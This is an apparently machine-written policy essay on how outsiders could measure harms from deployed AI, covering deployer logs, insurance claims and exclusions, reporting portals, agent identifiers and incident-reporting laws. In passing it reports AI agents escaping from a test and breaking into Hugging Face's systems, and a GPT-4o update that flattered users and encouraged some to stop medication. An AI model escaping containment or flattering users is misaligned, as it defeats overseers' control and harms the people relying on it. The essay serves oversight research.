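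The developer doesn't control these records, although its contract may restrict what the hospital can publish. The hospital also has its own reasons to keep quiet. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI scribe invents a critical note, the doctor misses the error and the patient dies of the misdiagnosis. The hospital or the doctor would then face the malpractice claim.

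*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an outside review process on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. The process involved interviewing the people responsible and rating the systems against good practice. This can find weaknesses in how an organization runs a system, but it doesn't count the people the system has harmed. A single deployer also has too few cases to study rare harms, so several hospitals would have to convert their logs to a common format, as Sentinel's insurers did. Deployers' logs from workplaces also don't cover people who talk to a general-purpose chatbot at home.

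### Insurance claims, and the move to exclude AI

State Farm kept track of failed tires because it could recover its money from the tire maker. Insurers may have the same incentive with AI. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy pays when a person or a piece of software breaks into the policyholder's systems. An insurer that paid for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could try to recover the cost from the agents' developer, so it would want to know whose agents they were.

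Most such claims would be hard to find today. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI losses. A death caused by an AI scribe would therefore be filed as ordinary malpractice, much as a billing code shared by all catheters doesn't identify a faulty one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to price cover for AI agents, had to assume the size of losses because no systematic claim histories exist.

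Insurers are moving to exclude the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but that nobody would know how widely the forms were used until policies came up for renewal.

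The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI. According to Stewarts, exclusions that would deny cover to a victim like Hugging Face were not yet common in cyber policies by early December.

Insurance exclusions for AI would deprive outsiders of claims data as well as leaving companies without cover. A company that knows its policy excludes AI has little reason to file a claim, and the insurer has no reason to investigate further once it has established that AI was involved. Some disputes would still go to court, where the documents are often public. The exclusions themselves are also hard to track. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which mapped who covers what, reconstructs some of them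 from press reports because the forms that insurers file with the states aren't always public.

A policy that covers AI explicitly produces much better data, because someone has to describe the system and label the claim. Such policies are still small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in coverage for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialize in AI say the largest developers may face liabilities of tens of billions of dollars. Before selling a policy, these insurers often run simulations to measure the system's failure rate, which the Journal calls a de facto audit. An insurer that would pay for failures has reason to test honestly, though it doesn't have to publish the results.

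*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers pool what they learn in one database. Each entry would list the underlying model and product version, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, any known cause and, where available, the agent's logs and redacted transcripts. More than 80% of deployments rely on three companies' models, so a fault in one model should produce similar claims at many insurers. A pooled database would show that pattern sooner. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act removes the antitrust obstacle to sharing claims data.

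Competition is the obstacle to the shared database, because insurers tend to hoard early data on a new risk to help them set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that hoarding won't be worthwhile, since AI changes so quickly that old claims soon lose their value. But this also weakens the case for the shared database. Lawsuits often take years to settle, and by then many claims would concern models that nobody uses any more. Incident reports arrive sooner, so they would be more useful for spotting a fault.

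The lead author works for an insurer that specializes in AI, and his co-authors include employees of other insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. They nevertheless cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. State Farm insured the drivers, not Firestone, whereas an insurer that covers an AI developer's liability would lose money if an outsider proved that the product does harm.

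The proposal also recommends that insurers work with developers to track how much AI each policyholder uses. That would supply a denominator for claim rates, but the data would again come from the developers. Policyholders' bills for AI services would be a more independent record. Either way, claims would cover mainly losses that companies suffer or have to pay for. A teenager who becomes more depressed because of a chatbot has no policy to claim on, and would appear in the data only if the family sued.

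### Public reporting portals

Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting". Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience to a portal, whose operator would group similar reports, look for patterns over time, and decide in advance which patterns would lead to action. The operator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or a non-profit. Dai and colleagues know of no such portal in mainstream use for AI.

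Existing incident databases collect news stories about all kinds of AI. Under this proposal, every report would concern the same system, so an analyst could compare one version with the next. If use grew by 2% in the week after an update while reports of one kind tripled, growth in use could not explain the increase. Publicity could explain it, as it did with Firestone's tires, so the analyst would need to check whether the increase began before the news stories.

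Informal reporting by users can already work. In April 2025 they complained online that an update to GPT-4o flattered people and encouraged some to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that these complaints spread because the fault was easy to notice and often funny. Complaints about a fault that affected only a few people, or that was dull to read about, would not have spread. A reporting portal, like the FDA's database, would also not record how many people used the product, so it could not show how common a fault was.

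A portal for reporting AI harms would have an advantage over a drug side-effect database because chatbot users can attach the conversation, while patients have to remember which pills they took. It would still miss harms that users never connect with the chatbot.

### Identifiers for models and agents

All these sources work better if they record which system was involved. An AI equivalent of a medical implant's identifier would name the model and its exact version. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tested how consumer chatbots answer health questions and found that the models changed without any traceable version identifier, so nobody could reliably repeat the tests.

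Agents need identifiers too. In a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for systems to identify and authenticate agents so that others can trace their actions. If OpenAI's agent had carried an identifier when it entered the Australian government's websites, the government could have learned whose it was from the sites' own records, without waiting for OpenAI's e-mail.

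As with drugs and implants, an AI agent's identifier is useful only if somebody has a reason to record it. Banks and online shops could create that reason by refusing to deal with agents that don't identify themselves. This would do little about criminals, or about open-weight models, whose users could remove the identifier.

### What the law gives outsiders

Most of the new reporting duties send information to governments.

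| Law | Who must provide what | Who receives it | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and providers and deployers of high-risk systems once those rules apply, report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office or national authorities | No duty to publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents | A state emergency office | No duty to publish the reports |
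| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | The state | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines provide data on request | Regulators and approved researchers | Data for research on risks to society |

Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports. They add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The reports also go to different authorities, and no EU body has to combine them.

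The thresholds for mandatory reporting are high. Even the year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, did not trigger reporting under California's SB 53, according to Goyal and colleagues. The law covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, but OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. From 2027, SB 53 also requires the state to prepare a yearly anonymized summary of incidents for the governor and the legislature. It protects some employees who warn the authorities of dangers, but not outside researchers.

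The Digital Services Act comes closest to a right of access. Researchers at non-profit research organizations can apply to a national regulator, and if the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data or ask the regulator to change the request. A company can object that the data would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides. This duty covers only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it applies to a chatbot's developer only if the Commission designates the chatbot as one of them.

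Outsiders who test products without permission are in a weaker position. Gorijavolu and colleagues created simulated patients with different locations, beliefs and circumstances to test whether chatbots would give them different health advice. The companies' terms of service, request limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing. Breaking a website's terms is generally a breach of contract rather than a crime, but the company can close the researcher's account, threaten legal action or sue.

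The researchers could have sent their questions through developers' programming interfaces (APIs), but these may lack the memory, location data and safety filters that shape what ordinary users see. They call for safe-harbor rules, under which companies would agree not to punish researchers who respect privacy and report problems responsibly. Computer-security researchers work under similar rules.

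### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and even aggregate counts can reveal them. If an outsider learns how many users in a town discussed suicide, and then how many did excluding one person, the difference shows whether that person did. The usual protection is to withhold small counts and have someone review each series of queries, but this removes the rarest harms from the results. To study those, researchers would have to rely on people who agree to share their chat histories, although the relatives and friends who appear in them have not consented.

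**Trade secrets.** Some of the information that evaluators want about how a company trains its models would also help its rivals. But the number of users who show signs of mania wouldn't tell rivals how to train a model, and NHTSA's decision to keep manufacturers' warranty data confidential shows how broadly companies can claim secrecy. When the information is a real trade secret, a developer may be able to offer auditors something else, such as more queries and computing power. In simulations, Goyal and colleagues found that these helped an auditor measure whether a model treats two groups differently more than seeing inside the model did. But seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting a developer that passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Both tests used small models the researchers had built, so the trade-off may be different for a large chatbot.

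**Cost.** METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, which suggests that donors will pay for evaluation of the most advanced models. Following hundreds of thousands of ordinary users for years is less glamorous and needs steadier funding. That funding could come from a fee on AI developers, set by law and paid to a regulator, like the drug company fees that help pay for Sentinel. Evaluators would then not have to negotiate with the companies they assess. However, the industry would have a say whenever the fee came up for renewal, as it has with Sentinel.

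Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so log data alone can't show whether chatbots make people lonely. Developers could solve much of this problem by, for example, giving an update to a randomly chosen half of their users for a month. Any difference in harm between the two groups beyond chance would be due to the update. Bengio and colleagues recommend real-world trials of mental-health effects with a cautious, gradual rollout, as in drug trials. Outsiders would need to know which users got which version, and they would still need health records or a survey to measure outcomes. The comparison would also miss any harm that both versions cause, just as comparing Vioxx with Celebrex would miss any harm that both drugs cause.
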